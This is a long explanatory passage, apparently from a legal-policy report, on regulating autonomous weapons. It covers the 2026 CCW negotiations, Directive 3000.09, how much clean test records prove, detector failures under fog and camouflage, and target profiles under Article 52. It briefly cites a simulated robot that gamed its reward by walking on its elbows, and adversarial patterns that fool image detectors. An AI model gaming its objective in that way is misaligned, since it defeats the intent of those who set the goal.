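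Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The chair's draft of 3 September still had the terms on predictability, so if Human Rights Watch is right that they are gone, governments removed them in the last day and a half.

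Part of the idea seems to have survived. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report a week later and described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable, because a user may understand that a weapon sometimes behaves erratically.

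It is less clear whether the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit kept its December wording. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained in a later paper that the experts had only confirmed general principles of IHL, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not enter the final text. But on the last evening, Türkiye's delegate still counted paragraph 32, where the July draft had placed the ban, among the paragraphs that used the word "must". The difference matters less in law than in diplomacy, because the duty to foresee and limit effects comes from Additional Protocol I and customary law, whatever the experts wrote.

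Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version refers only to IHL, while earlier versions referred to international law in general. The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles one the United States proposed during the session. Norway's delegate understood the American phrase to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. The narrowing may therefore be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests, and governments may well argue about it later.

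Whether the elements apply to a mission can depend on the definition in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last evening the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a navy cannot exempt a gun merely by calling it defensive.

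The definition excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target, or a "specific group of targets", and decide the timing. The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have picked out such a group themselves, for example a particular formation. A category of targets does not qualify. The elements may not apply if a commander sends a drone against twelve lorries that a patrol has just seen at a ford, but they do apply if the order is to attack any army lorry on the road. Assessors should be wary when a commander claims to have picked out a specific group, because a drone that arrives an hour later and cannot tell those twelve lorries from others is in practice attacking a category.

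### Must a user apply every measure?

In the final session, delegates disagreed over whether the measures were obligations. According to the UN transcript, the ICRC's delegate argued that every measure is required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will differ from case to case, and added that Egypt had made the same point that morning. Bangladesh's delegate also wanted clear obligations, and objected that expressions such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

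Canada's delegate took the opposite view and did not believe the measures were "existing or cumulative obligations". On this view, the law does not already require each measure, a state need not apply them all together, and the context determines which are necessary. Israel's delegate described the measures as practical tools that may help in particular circumstances, and proposed introducing the list with the words "can include, where appropriate". The Israeli delegate said the United States and South Korea understood the paragraph in the same way.

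The chair's proposed opening sentence made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever". Pakistan's delegate preferred an obligation and did not want states to pick only the measures that suited them, but asked that the group at least not make the measures optional if it could not agree to make them mandatory. A sentence like this helps to produce consensus, but it lets each government interpret it in its own way.

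The ICRC's position is less rigid than it first sounds. Its delegate pointed out that two of the four measures already contained the word "can", so a user must be able to take those measures but need not always do so, and that the text sets no precise limit on area or time. Suppose a warship in open water has a defensive gun with a timer, and the crew leaves the gun on for a whole six-hour watch. On the ICRC's reading, the crew meets the requirement on duration because the timer lets it limit how long the gun stays on. Israel would presumably not object either.

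The two sides disagree about weapons that cannot be stopped after launch. Suppose a drone has no radio link or self-destruct mechanism, but its battery lasts only ten minutes and its search area is empty desert. On the ICRC's reading, the drone fails because it lacks one of the required measures. On the Canadian or Israeli reading, the short flight and empty desert may make up for the inability to stop it. The adopted text, as 日本時事新聞 summarizes it, requires the ability to stop a weapon only as far as is feasible. That slightly helps the drone's defenders, although they would have to explain why fitting a self-destruct mechanism was not feasible.

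The ICRC has the better argument about the purpose of a safeguard, since a user who may skip a measure whenever it seems inappropriate can usually find a reason to skip it. Canada and Israel have the stronger case on existing law, because Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I require a result and reasonable care in reaching it, but do not list technical measures. The ICRC's delegate answered that the measures reflect existing military practice, but armies may follow a practice because it is useful, without believing that the law requires it.

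Even a strict obligation would settle less than either side implies. If states had to limit the duration of every mission, a limit of eleven months would satisfy the wording. The length has to be based on the limit's purpose, which is to keep the effects foreseeable and under control. An assessor can therefore make progress without resolving the dispute, by requiring the user to account for every measure and justify any that is missing. This also works under the Israeli reading, because someone has to decide whether a measure is "appropriate" before leaving it out.

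The delegates also disagreed about measure C. Israel objected to a rule that a weapon may not change its mission parameters unless a human makes or authorizes the change. Its delegate argued that lawful updates can happen within limits that people have set in advance, and proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL. This would weaken the safeguard considerably, because an assessor can verify fairly easily whether software can redraw its own search area, but would find it much harder to verify that the software will do so only in lawful ways. Türkiye's delegate read the rule more modestly, as allowing autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters that a human has already authorized.

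Türkiye also stated for the record that, in its view, the elements create no new obligations. Where they use "must", it said, they restate existing duties, which apply to each state only as far as its own obligations under international law extend. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that the wording reflects customary law. This matters in practice because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. An assessor cannot treat a paragraph of the elements as binding on a Turkish commander without showing that a treaty or custom independently requires the same thing. The delegate's list of "must" paragraphs did not include paragraph 36, which then contained the measures. This suggests that paragraph 36 used a softer verb, although the list was expressly incomplete.

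### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The member states of the CCW met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. They endorsed the elements, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and instructed the experts to turn them into a full document by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The experts are to set out how existing IHL applies to these weapons, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs further development. Their report, due in 2028, will recommend a legal form for the document, which could be a binding protocol.

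The governments came to the conference with different plans for what the experts should produce and by when. In a working paper, the United States argued for a non-binding document, because states could start using it without ratifying it and revise it as technology changed. It saw no proof that new legal restrictions were necessary, and proposed a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. The conference chose ten days of meetings a year, as the United States had proposed, but kept the earlier deadline of 2028.

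Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on "develop". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

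Both descriptions are fair. The experts' earlier task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. But they still work by consensus, so one government can block a recommendation for a binding protocol. Most governments want binding rules. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

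Even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate told the conference's preparatory committee in September that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. If Russia, Israel and the United States stayed outside, the protocol would not bind some of the main producers and users of these weapons. Until 2028 at the earliest, an assessor will have to work with existing law, a set of endorsed but non-binding elements, and any rules each armed force has adopted.

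### The American directive

The US Defense Department's rules on these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The edition of 25 January 2023 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before it continues.

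That edition was probably still in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, quoted the directive's definition in February 2025, and the legal scholar Sari (2026) cites the January 2023 edition in a paper on target selection. But the department can issue a new edition without the consent of Congress or any other country, so an assessor should check the date of the edition before relying on the clause.

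Within the department, the clause has more practical force than the Geneva elements because it applies to weapons that American engineers are building and testing now. Testers can also check compliance without interpreting a treaty, by seeing whether the weapon stops or asks for operator input when it reaches the edge of its area or runs out of time. A drone with a forty-minute limit that flies on for an hour fails the test.

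But the clause measures the weapon against what the commander intended. If a commander intends a one-week search of a populated valley, a weapon that stays inside the valley and stops after a week complies with the clause. The commander may still have broken the law by launching it without being able to foresee the effects. A successful test under the directive shows that a weapon keeps to its limits, but the user still has to justify those limits.

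## Assessing predictability

A weapon that stays within its time and area limits can still strike the wrong target. To judge how likely that is, an assessor needs to know whether the weapon is reliable, whether anyone understands how it selects a target, and whether the user can foresee its effects in the setting where it will be used. Evidence of reliability is the easiest to collect, and people readily mistake it for evidence of the other two.

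### Reliability, process and effects

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), based on a meeting with independent experts on robotics and AI, distinguishes reliability from two senses of predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended, without malfunctions. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of the process by which the weapon carries out its task. In the broad sense, it is knowledge of the outcome of activating the weapon in a given situation.

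An anti-personnel mine may explode reliably, and everyone knows that enough weight sets it off, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. Similarly, the user of a Harpy cannot tell which radar it will find or who will be nearby.

A weapon's effects can also be predictable when the weapon is unreliable or hard to explain. A grenade with a one-in-ten chance of being a dud is unreliable, but a soldier who throws it into an empty trench knows the worst that can happen. A torpedo may find its target with a neural network, software that learns from examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain how. But if the only vessel within range is an enemy frigate, the user can still foresee what it will hit.

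The broad sense matters most because the legal test concerns effects. The narrow sense is useful mainly for working out what the weapon will do in untested situations. The Phalanx fires only at objects that pass its checks on direction, path and speed. If the minimum speed is set high, an engineer can conclude without a test that it will not fire at an anchored fishing boat. Engineers cannot make this kind of deduction about a neural network, because its developers gave it examples instead of rules and do not know exactly what it learned from them. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, which met the terms of the reward and involved no malfunction.

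*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with "understandability". A system should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can follow. But *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), which announced the study, acknowledged that it was unclear how to measure or enforce adequate levels of either. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) added that neither quality is static or universally measurable, since both depend on the setting and on how well the operator understands the system. An engineer who spent a year testing a drone may be able to predict what it will do when a lieutenant who received it last week cannot. If a manufacturer states that a weapon "is predictable", the assessor should therefore ask which operators and settings the claim covers.

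Lawyers are still debating whether an attack can comply with the rule of distinction if nobody can explain why the software chose its target. The Lieber Institute's legal commentary *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists this first among its ten questions. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I concerns what an attack is directed at, which a user could in principle establish from tests alone. But if nobody can explain the software's choice, test results are the only evidence in the weapon's favor.

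### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

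(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. A single failure raises the bound by more than half, as the last column shows.

| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
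| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A weapon that fails more than 1 per cent of the time would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Three hundred clean trials are therefore evidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and the true rate may be far lower. Twenty successful demonstrations are much weaker evidence, because a weapon that fails one time in eight would still have about a 7 per cent chance of producing them.

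Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends partly on how often the army will use the weapon. Over fifty launches, a weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. If the failures are false matches, their number also grows with the area, because a larger area usually contains more civilian objects.

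The assessor has to check what the testers counted. Suppose a drone designed to attack army lorries found and hit one in each of 300 trials. A civilian lorry came into view in only 12 of those trials, and the drone ignored it each time. For the risk to civilian lorries, *n* is therefore 12, not 300, and the results rule out only false-match rates above 22 per cent.

Trials also have to be independent, which repeated looks at the same scene are not. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of software on 3,316 frames of military footage. If a detector had made no mistakes, the formula would give a bound of 0.09 per cent. But the frames came from only 80 videos, and frames from one video tend to show the same vehicles in the same light. Counting each video as one trial would raise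 the bound to 3.7 per cent. Even that is optimistic, because all the videos were shot at two sites.

### Conditions the tests left out

The formula also holds only if the trials are representative of actual use. Suppose a drone has passed 300 trials in clear weather, so its failure rate there is probably below 1 per cent, but it has never been tested in fog, where it would fail 10 per cent of the time. Even another 3,000 trials in clear weather would not reveal this problem. If a fifth of all launches take place in fog, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent, and the rate for launches in fog would be 10 per cent.

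Public research often has this gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that well-known test sets for tracking drones contain only footage shot in clear air, even at night. *AegisBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in aerial search and rescue, where researchers had tested their software for finding people only in clear conditions, apart from one supplement with artificial fog, snow, ice and motion blur. Armies may test more widely in secret, but an assessor should not assume that they do.

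*COD10K-C* (2026) tested three detectors on 2,026 pictures of camouflaged objects, using 40 combinations of image fault and severity, and found that poor images can greatly reduce performance.

Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, day and night, and five types of civilian vehicle make 120 combinations, which would require 36,000 trials at 300 each. It is usually easier to forbid launches in untested conditions. The ICRC likewise holds that a simpler setting makes a system more predictable. For example, engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, largely because less happens in the sky.

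Liezenga and colleagues' results give an idea of how badly software can do on unfamiliar material. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO and arms companies including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on footage that their own consortium had recorded, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The footage showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, some of them hidden by trees, in snow in Norway and in milder, sometimes rainy weather in France. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent. This measure combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, but a score of 30 per cent does not mean that the detector found 30 per cent of the targets.

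The researchers then retrained the detectors on civilian drone footage of Chinese towns and cities. This improved the results on aerial footage but made them worse on ground footage. An improvement in one setting is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in another.

These scores do not describe any weapon in service. An army would train its software on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one respect, because the scoring put tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle", and did not penalise detectors for confusing them.

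Training on military images leaves a similar problem, as Stein, Eker and colleagues found in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. Its performance fell substantially on 303 photographs of real vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. When they added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set, average precision across the vehicle types rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral covers.

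Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The detector had difficulty telling similar types of vehicle apart. The test included the Russian T-90 and German Leopard 2 tanks, and a weapon that confuses them could attack its own side. The gains are encouraging, but they came from preparing for kinds of camouflage the researchers already knew about.

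An enemy who knows that a weapon uses software to recognise targets can go beyond ordinary camouflage and use patterns designed to fool it. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In *R-PGA* (2026), a specially computed paint pattern on a model car cut the average precision of an older detector from 0.91 to 0.28, averaged over three levels of light. The researchers photographed a 1:24 scale model from less than half a metre away, so the result may not hold for a tank on a battlefield, and newer detectors may resist better. But the experiment exposes a weakness in the 3/*n* calculation, which treats each failure as a matter of chance, whereas an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it every time.

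### Shared faults, swarms and updates

Suppose an army launches 200 identical drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about two drones will fail. If the cause is a fault in their shared software, triggered by conditions that arise on one day in a hundred, all 200 will fail on that day and none will fail on the others. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but 200 drones failing at once could kill a great many people.

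Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, gives a civilian example of a fault shared by every copy of a system. The American company Waymo had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. A human driver with that habit would endanger only the children on one route, but Waymo's whole fleet had the fault. A test on a single drone cannot rule out a shared fault, because every copy would have passed the same test. The commander can reduce the danger by launching a few drones and checking what they hit before sending the rest.

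Drones that exchange information can also fail in ways that no single drone would. Ten drones form 45 pairs that can affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. The ICRC warns that swarms can produce "emergent" behaviour that nobody predicted, and Spazian and colleagues describe feedback loops between systems. For example, one drone might mistake a bus for a missile launcher and pass on its position, and nine others might treat the report as confirmation. Three hundred successful flights by single drones don't test how the swarm behaves, so the testers have to fly the whole swarm at the size the army plans to use.

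A test record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains a neural network after the weapon has been approved, *n* strictly goes back to zero, because retraining can change how the network responds to images unrelated to the update. With rule-based software, engineers may be able to show that a change to the fuel gauge cannot affect the choice of target, and so keep counting the earlier trials. Some software continues to learn in the field, so nobody has tested the version that carries out the attack. The ICRC notes that most civilian developers stop training before deployment, because training during deployment leads to more errors.

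The enemy may adapt even if the weapon's software stays the same. If tank crews start welding metal cages onto their turrets to stop drones, trials on bare tanks become much less useful.

### Evidence from use

The best evidence would come from combat, but armed forces seldom share it. Cummings therefore studied self-driving cars, because American regulators require companies to report crashes. She classified crashes in California in 2023 and found that 50 per cent involved a possible false detection. Typically, the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent followed missed detections, and 7 per cent followed planning mistakes. The developers had anticipated only the last two types. They discovered the other two, which accounted for five crashes in six, only after putting the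 cars on the road.

These are shares of crashes, so they give no error rate per kilometre, let alone per attack. The figure for false detections is also uncertain, because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions. Such collisions make up about 30 per cent of crashes among human drivers too, and some of the cars may have braked for good reason. The finding about what developers failed to anticipate applies to weapons better than the percentages do. It probably understates the problem, because few people on a city street try to deceive the cars, as an enemy might try to deceive a weapon.

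Cummings concludes that armies need physical test ranges, since faults in a weapon tested only in simulation may stay hidden until it reaches the battlefield. The ICRC explains that engineers must know the critical situations in advance to build a faithful simulation, and the situations that matter are the ones they have not thought of. Simulation is still useful for finding faults cheaply, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none remain.

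An army can keep collecting evidence after a weapon enters service. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses checking deployed software for signs that its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. This is practical for a reusable drone that brings its recordings home, but if a drone explodes on its target, the army has only the data it transmitted before impact.

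The weapon's own confidence scores are a poor substitute for such records. Recognition software often attaches a score to its output, such as "94% pedestrian", and the ICRC asks what such a score means for reliability. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines a common family of methods that estimate a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs. These methods tend to overestimate accuracy when conditions change, so a user who relies on them may be falsely reassured when a warning would be most useful.

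### Reasonable anticipation

No amount of testing can rule out failure, and the law does not require it to. Singapore's delegate made the same point at the 2026 Geneva talks and wanted the text to keep the word "anticipated" when referring to effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate relied on ICRC commentaries under which lawyers assess a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. Canada's delegate was open to adding "reasonably". The British delegate pointed out that Article 57 already concerns expected effects and anticipated military advantage.

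The law requires a reasonable expectation of how a weapon will behave, not certainty. A gunner cannot know exactly where each shell will land, so a rule that required certainty would ban artillery along with autonomous weapons. But the expectation must cover the weapon's expected use in combat, which includes fog, nets and decoys. Successful tests on a quiet range in sunny weather are not enough to make it reasonable.

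*Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's 2021 study of data faults in military systems, raises the harder problem of failures that nobody can foresee. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, he describes the ways in which autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian and colleagues write that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But they add that everyone knows these systems fail, and that this knowledge might itself count as anticipating harm.

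A user can anticipate how often an autonomous weapon may fail, and how badly, without knowing why. Suppose tests support a failure rate below 1 per cent, but nobody can name the causes of the failures. The commander can still consider what the weapon could hit if it went wrong. In empty desert it would hit only sand, but beside a refugee camp the same uncertainty could make the launch unlawful. The user therefore has to foresee the worst plausible outcome as well as the likely one.

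Some would still like the rules to require predictability by name, although governments appear to have dropped the word from the 2026 elements. When negotiators deleted it from an earlier draft, Human Rights Watch asked them to restore a duty to ensure effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use", arguing that human control is not meaningful without these qualities. A duty to field only weapons with predictable effects would also allow time for testing, because it would fall on the defence ministry years before an attack. A duty to anticipate effects falls mainly on the people who plan and order the attack, who do not have time to run 3,000 trials.

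Opponents can answer that existing law already covers effects, and that a requirement without a measure would let a ministry declare any weapon adequate. Holland Michel recommended developing standard metrics, according to a summary of the study, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. The lack of a measure is a weakness, but "adequately" is no vaguer than "excessive" in the rule on proportionality, which armies apply anyway. The wording that Human Rights Watch wanted also refers to effects and to the people responsible for them, so it doesn't treat predictability as a fixed property of a machine. An explicit requirement would probably help, mainly by obliging somebody to produce evidence, though an assessor can ask for the same evidence without one.

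### The evidence to demand

The assessor should ask for the full test report, because a headline percentage leaves out too much. The report should include the number of trials, what counted as a failure, and how many trials included civilian objects that the weapon might have attacked. It should also show who ran the trials and how many different days, sites and vehicles they covered. Results for fog, darkness or woodland should appear separately, since a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. The report should describe every failure, including any the testers set aside as anomalies. At least some trials should be physical, and some should pit the weapon against a team trying to fool it.

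The test record then has to match the mission. The software version on the weapon must be the one in the report, or the manufacturer must show why the difference cannot affect targeting. The weather, terrain, season and the enemy's known tricks must all fall within the range that the testers covered. If the plan calls for twenty drones that share data, the report must include trials with that many drones sharing data.

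An army can also directly test how well users can predict the weapon's behavior. Before a new series of trials, the officers who will launch the weapon write down what they expect it to attack and ignore. The testers then compare these predictions with the results. An officer whose predictions are often wrong cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, even if it rarely malfunctions.

Some answers should make an assessor suspicious. "Accuracy of 98 per cent" means little without the number of trials, and less if the testers used images from the same collection as the training set. A confidence score is no substitute for an error rate, because it does not show how often the system is wrong. A promise that the software has improved since the tests is a reason to ask for new tests. A report of no failures in a crowded city deserves more doubt than one that lists failures, because the testers may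 not have looked carefully. Armies have legitimate reasons to keep results secret, but an outside analyst who cannot see them should record the failure rate as unknown rather than low.

When the evidence is missing, a cautious assessor can assume that the weapon will attack anything within reach that roughly resembles what it is meant to hit. For a weapon that targets air-defence radars, that means every radar transmitter in the area, including the one at the civilian airport, and for a drone that targets army lorries, every large vehicle. If the other limits would keep the expected harm lawful even then, the launch may pass the legal test, although it would still breach the ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC recommends. If they would not, the army needs more trials or a narrower mission.

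## Limits on what the weapon may attack

An officer may order an attack on "enemy air-defence radars", but the weapon receives only a frequency band and a pulse pattern, and it dives at whatever transmits a matching signal. A limit on targets therefore works only as well as the sensor readings match the legal category they represent.

### How a profile stands in for a category

*Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by the campaign group Article 36, compares the things the user means to attack with the things that meet the conditions in the weapon's target profile. With landmines, the two can differ widely. A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is any weight above 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a child or a sheep can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms. This narrower profile excludes most people on foot but still includes a farmer's tractor, because a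 pressure sensor cannot distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

A radar emission is a better stand-in than weight, because an air-defence radar has to transmit to do its military job. But the profile misses a radar its crew has switched off, and it may include a civilian transmitter with a similar signal.

Few civilian objects have the heat and shape of a tank or troop carrier. But some armies build armoured ambulances on the same hulls as their troop carriers, and a sensor that detects only heat and outline will miss the red cross on the side. A knocked-out tank can stay warm for some time, and a tank whose crew has decided to surrender may look just like one about to fire.

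Target profiles based on ordinary vehicle types are worse. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. When the profile is a human figure, a sensor can measure hardly anything that distinguishes the people a soldier may attack from those a soldier must spare.

A commander needs to know which objects a profile accepts as targets, but not its threshold values. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles, when nobody has checked whether it also attacks taxis. Machine learning makes the problem harder because the objects that the software wrongly accepts may not resemble the target in any way a person would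 notice, so an assessor cannot list them by thinking about what a tank looks like.

### Nature, location, purpose and use

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. Nature means that the object is military in itself, use means what the enemy is doing with it now, and purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it later.

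| Ground | Example | What typically ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A warship, a tank or a military radar | Destruction, capture or surrender |
| Location | A hill overlooking a supply road | The front line moves |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross | The enemy changes its plan |
| Use | A hotel that houses troops | The troops leave |

A hill or a bridge can look the same to a sensor after it has stopped being a military objective, and so can a hotel, unless the sensor can detect who is inside.

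An object that is military by nature is not always a lawful target under Article 52. A tank in a museum was built for war, but destroying it offers no military advantage. The ICRC therefore claims only that the contribution such objects make to military action varies less, and depends less on context, than that of other objects.

### The bus that returns to service

The ICRC illustrates the danger of the other categories with a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Adding times to the example shows when the bus's legal status changes. At 9:00 the enemy army takes over a city bus and puts forty soldiers on board. The bus drops them near the front at 9:40, and by 10:10 it is back on its normal route, collecting nurses for their shift.

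At 9:15 a commander with a remotely guided missile could lawfully aim at the bus, provided the expected harm to civilians, including people in the street, was not excessive. Suppose the commander instead launches an autonomous weapon at 9:15, with that model of bus as its profile and an hour to search. The weapon may find the same bus at 10:12, when the bus is no longer a lawful target. It is then a false match, even though its outline, heat and speed have not changed.

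The bus is harder to classify between 9:40 and 10:10, when it returns empty. If the army means to send it back for more soldiers, it may still be a military objective by purpose, but the commander would have to know the army's plan, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. Under the Protocol, an attacker in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians must presume that it is civilian.

A search that ended at 9:35 would keep the weapon from hitting the bus on its way back, but not from hitting another bus of the same model that had never carried a soldier. To rule out that mistake, the commander would need to know where every such bus was for the whole twenty minutes. A commander who knew that much could usually pick out the right bus personally and would have little need for a weapon that searches.

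### Allowing only objectives by nature

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature because of cases like the bus. It argues that the user has to make sure, at activation, that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, and that this is only realistic for targets whose status is unlikely to change before the strike. It also argues that such targets are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that listens for one type of enemy submarine. The ICRC points out that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, so the rule would require little change.

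The argument from stable status is the strongest of these. Whether a military object is easy to recognise depends on the sensor. An army lorry is a borderline case, because the army owns it and uses it only for war, yet it may have been built on the same production line as a grocer's lorry. Even if lawyers agreed that it was military by nature, a heat sensor could not distinguish it from the grocer's. The rule protects civilians only if the target profile relies on features that make the object military, such as a gun turret or the signal of a fire-control radar. That protection also depends on the rule's wording. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS referred to "military objects", a looser phrase that a government could stretch to cover a requisitioned bus, and even that restriction was later removed.

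The bus example can also support the view that existing law is enough, which Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to Russia and the United States. Existing law already forbids the strike at 10:12 and allows one at 9:15, so a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature would ban only attacks that are now lawful. In some wars the rule would also favour one side, because autonomous weapons could attack an army's tanks but not the pick-up trucks in which an armed group moved its fighters. This might encourage others to use civilian vehicles.

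The rule would not give the pick-up trucks immunity, since a person could still choose one and attack it. The attacker would lose the ability to strike a truck only where jamming or a shortage of operators prevented a person from doing this. That loss is real, but it arises mostly when nobody is watching the truck and nobody can say whether it still carries fighters.

The two sides disagree less about the content of the law than they seem to. The ICRC itself describes its proposals as additions to IHL, so that the elements do more than restate it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether commanders will apply a general duty well enough without a specific rule. Some delegations rejected other concepts in the text, notably human control, because existing IHL does not contain them. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet present-day challenges, not whether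 the words have appeared in IHL before (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That reply is fair in a negotiation over new rules, but it does not help an assessor who has to say what the law requires today.

A target profile that covers lorries might well be lawful for a short search on an isolated road that only army convoys use. The user would have to show how they know this about the road.

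### Weapons that target people

A person's legal status can depend on intent, which a camera may not show. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief is taking them to help the enemy, the thief is directly participating in hostilities, and a soldier may attack for as long as that participation lasts. Attacking the thief is unlawful if the motive is to sell the weapons for personal gain.

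Soldiers also lose their status as lawful targets when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, and this can happen within seconds. There is no single agreed gesture for surrender. Some states treat a white flag as an offer to surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy line to get medical help.

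In the earlier example, the autonomous gun on the fenced strip of farmland was assumed to hold fire whenever someone lay down or raised both hands. That assumption was optimistic, partly because the software might fail and partly because attackers can crawl if the gun spares everyone who is lying down. The defenders then have a strong reason to change the profile so that the gun also fires at people on the ground, including most of the badly wounded.

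The ICRC adds that using such weapons at scale may breach the ban on denying quarter, that is, fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that strikes every human figure in a valley will also strike anyone who has surrendered. The ICRC also worries about use outside war. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and so might armed groups or criminals. These worries are good reasons to control who gets the weapons, but weaker reasons to restrict their use on a battlefield, since a state could ban police use separately.

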